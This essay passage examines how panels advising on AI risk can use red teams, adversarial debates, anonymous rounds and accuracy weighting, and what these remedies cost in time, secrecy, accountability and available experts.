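A red team looks for flaws in someone else's plan or conclusion. In July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the UK's four governments regularly use red teams to challenge the evidence, policies and advice behind their preparations for civil emergencies. The Inquiry said these teams "should be brought in from outside of government and the Civil Service" (reproduced in the Scottish Government's progress update, *UK Covid-19 Inquiry*, 2026).

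The condition that red teams be external deals with common background, since officials who share a department's assumptions may not think to question them. UK ministers agreed that red teams are effective but were non-committal about bringing in external ones, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. The Scottish Government began with a scoping exercise that it planned to finish by July 2025.

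A red team's job is to object, so the mere fact that it objects is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. It might produce a plausible criticism of 95% of unsafe models and 80% of safe ones, in which case a criticism should multiply the odds that a model is unsafe by only about 1.2. If the team instead demonstrates a way around a safeguard, and could do so for 60% of unsafe models but only 5% of safe ones, the odds should rise twelvefold. A red team therefore helps most when it can run its own tests. Without tests, it can still find mistakes in the panel's reasoning, but the panel has to judge each objection on its merits.

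Red-team members may not believe their own objections. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute instead brought together people who sincerely disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. There were 11 sceptics, mainly superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, all experts in relevant fields. Each side read and debated the other's arguments at length, but neither changed its estimate much. The concerned group put the risk at 20% and the sceptics at 0.12%.

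The participants also looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. The average gap between a sceptic and a concerned participant was 22.7 percentage points. The most useful question was whether an evaluator would find before 2030 that an AI model had highly dangerous abilities, but it reduced the gap by only 1.2 points. In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, Rosenberg (2025) presents the project as an exploration of the limits of adversarial collaboration, in which opponents study their disagreement together.

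The debate is still useful to someone who has to use the two groups' advice, because it makes it less likely that either side hadn't heard the other's case and shows that both could resist pressure to agree. It doesn't establish which side is right or how to combine their estimates. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. A panel that published only one of these numbers would hide the disagreement and its choice of method.

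### What the remedies cost

Procedures that limit members' influence on each other can take little time. In the experiment with groups of 20, the first estimate, the exchange and the final estimate took four and a half minutes in total. Anonymous rounds among busy experts take longer, and the Delphi study of AI risks lasted from September to November 2025. New tests may take longer still, and that delay is easier to accept before a release than during an incident like the one involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

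Secrecy makes independent tests harder to arrange. A second team needs access to an unreleased model, and every team with access is another possible source of a leak. The problem is worst for the most dangerous models, such as those that can break into well-protected systems, but a second opinion is also most valuable for these models. Having evaluators work in the company's offices reduces the risk of a leak, but they may come to depend on the company's staff and tools.

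Anonymity protects members from social pressure but also makes it harder to hold them responsible for bad advice. The FDA addressed this by keeping votes hidden until everyone has voted and then publishing them with names. An AI panel could do the same with written first judgements, although members who expect publication may write what is safest for their reputations. The panel could instead publish the judgements without names, which would show the spread of opinion but not any member's conflict of interest.

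Weighting members by accuracy raises another question of accountability. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) distinguishes between judging a procedure by how well it finds the truth and by whether members accept it as fair. Governments that helped appoint a UN panel might reject a formula that gave their region's experts less weight, even if it made the panel more accurate.

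The number of qualified people may be the hardest limit. Two panels of nine and a red team of five need 23 experts, none of whom should depend on the developer or on one another. The field is so small that the two main international assessments already share Bengio and several other people. A second panel drawn from the same circle would add few independent judgements. Recruiting from other fields helps only if the newcomers can learn enough about frontier AI to keep their errors below the level at which adding an outsider harms the panel's judgement.

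AI panels have so far done more to broaden their evidence and membership than to limit members' influence on one another. The EU's rules provide for independent tests and requests for company data, and the UN panel recruits across countries and disciplines. But none of the panels described earlier has published a rule requiring members to record separate judgements before discussion, although this would take very little effort. Without such records, nobody can apply Palley and Soll's correction to these panels' advice, weight members by their accuracy, or calculate how strongly members' errors correlate once the answers are known.
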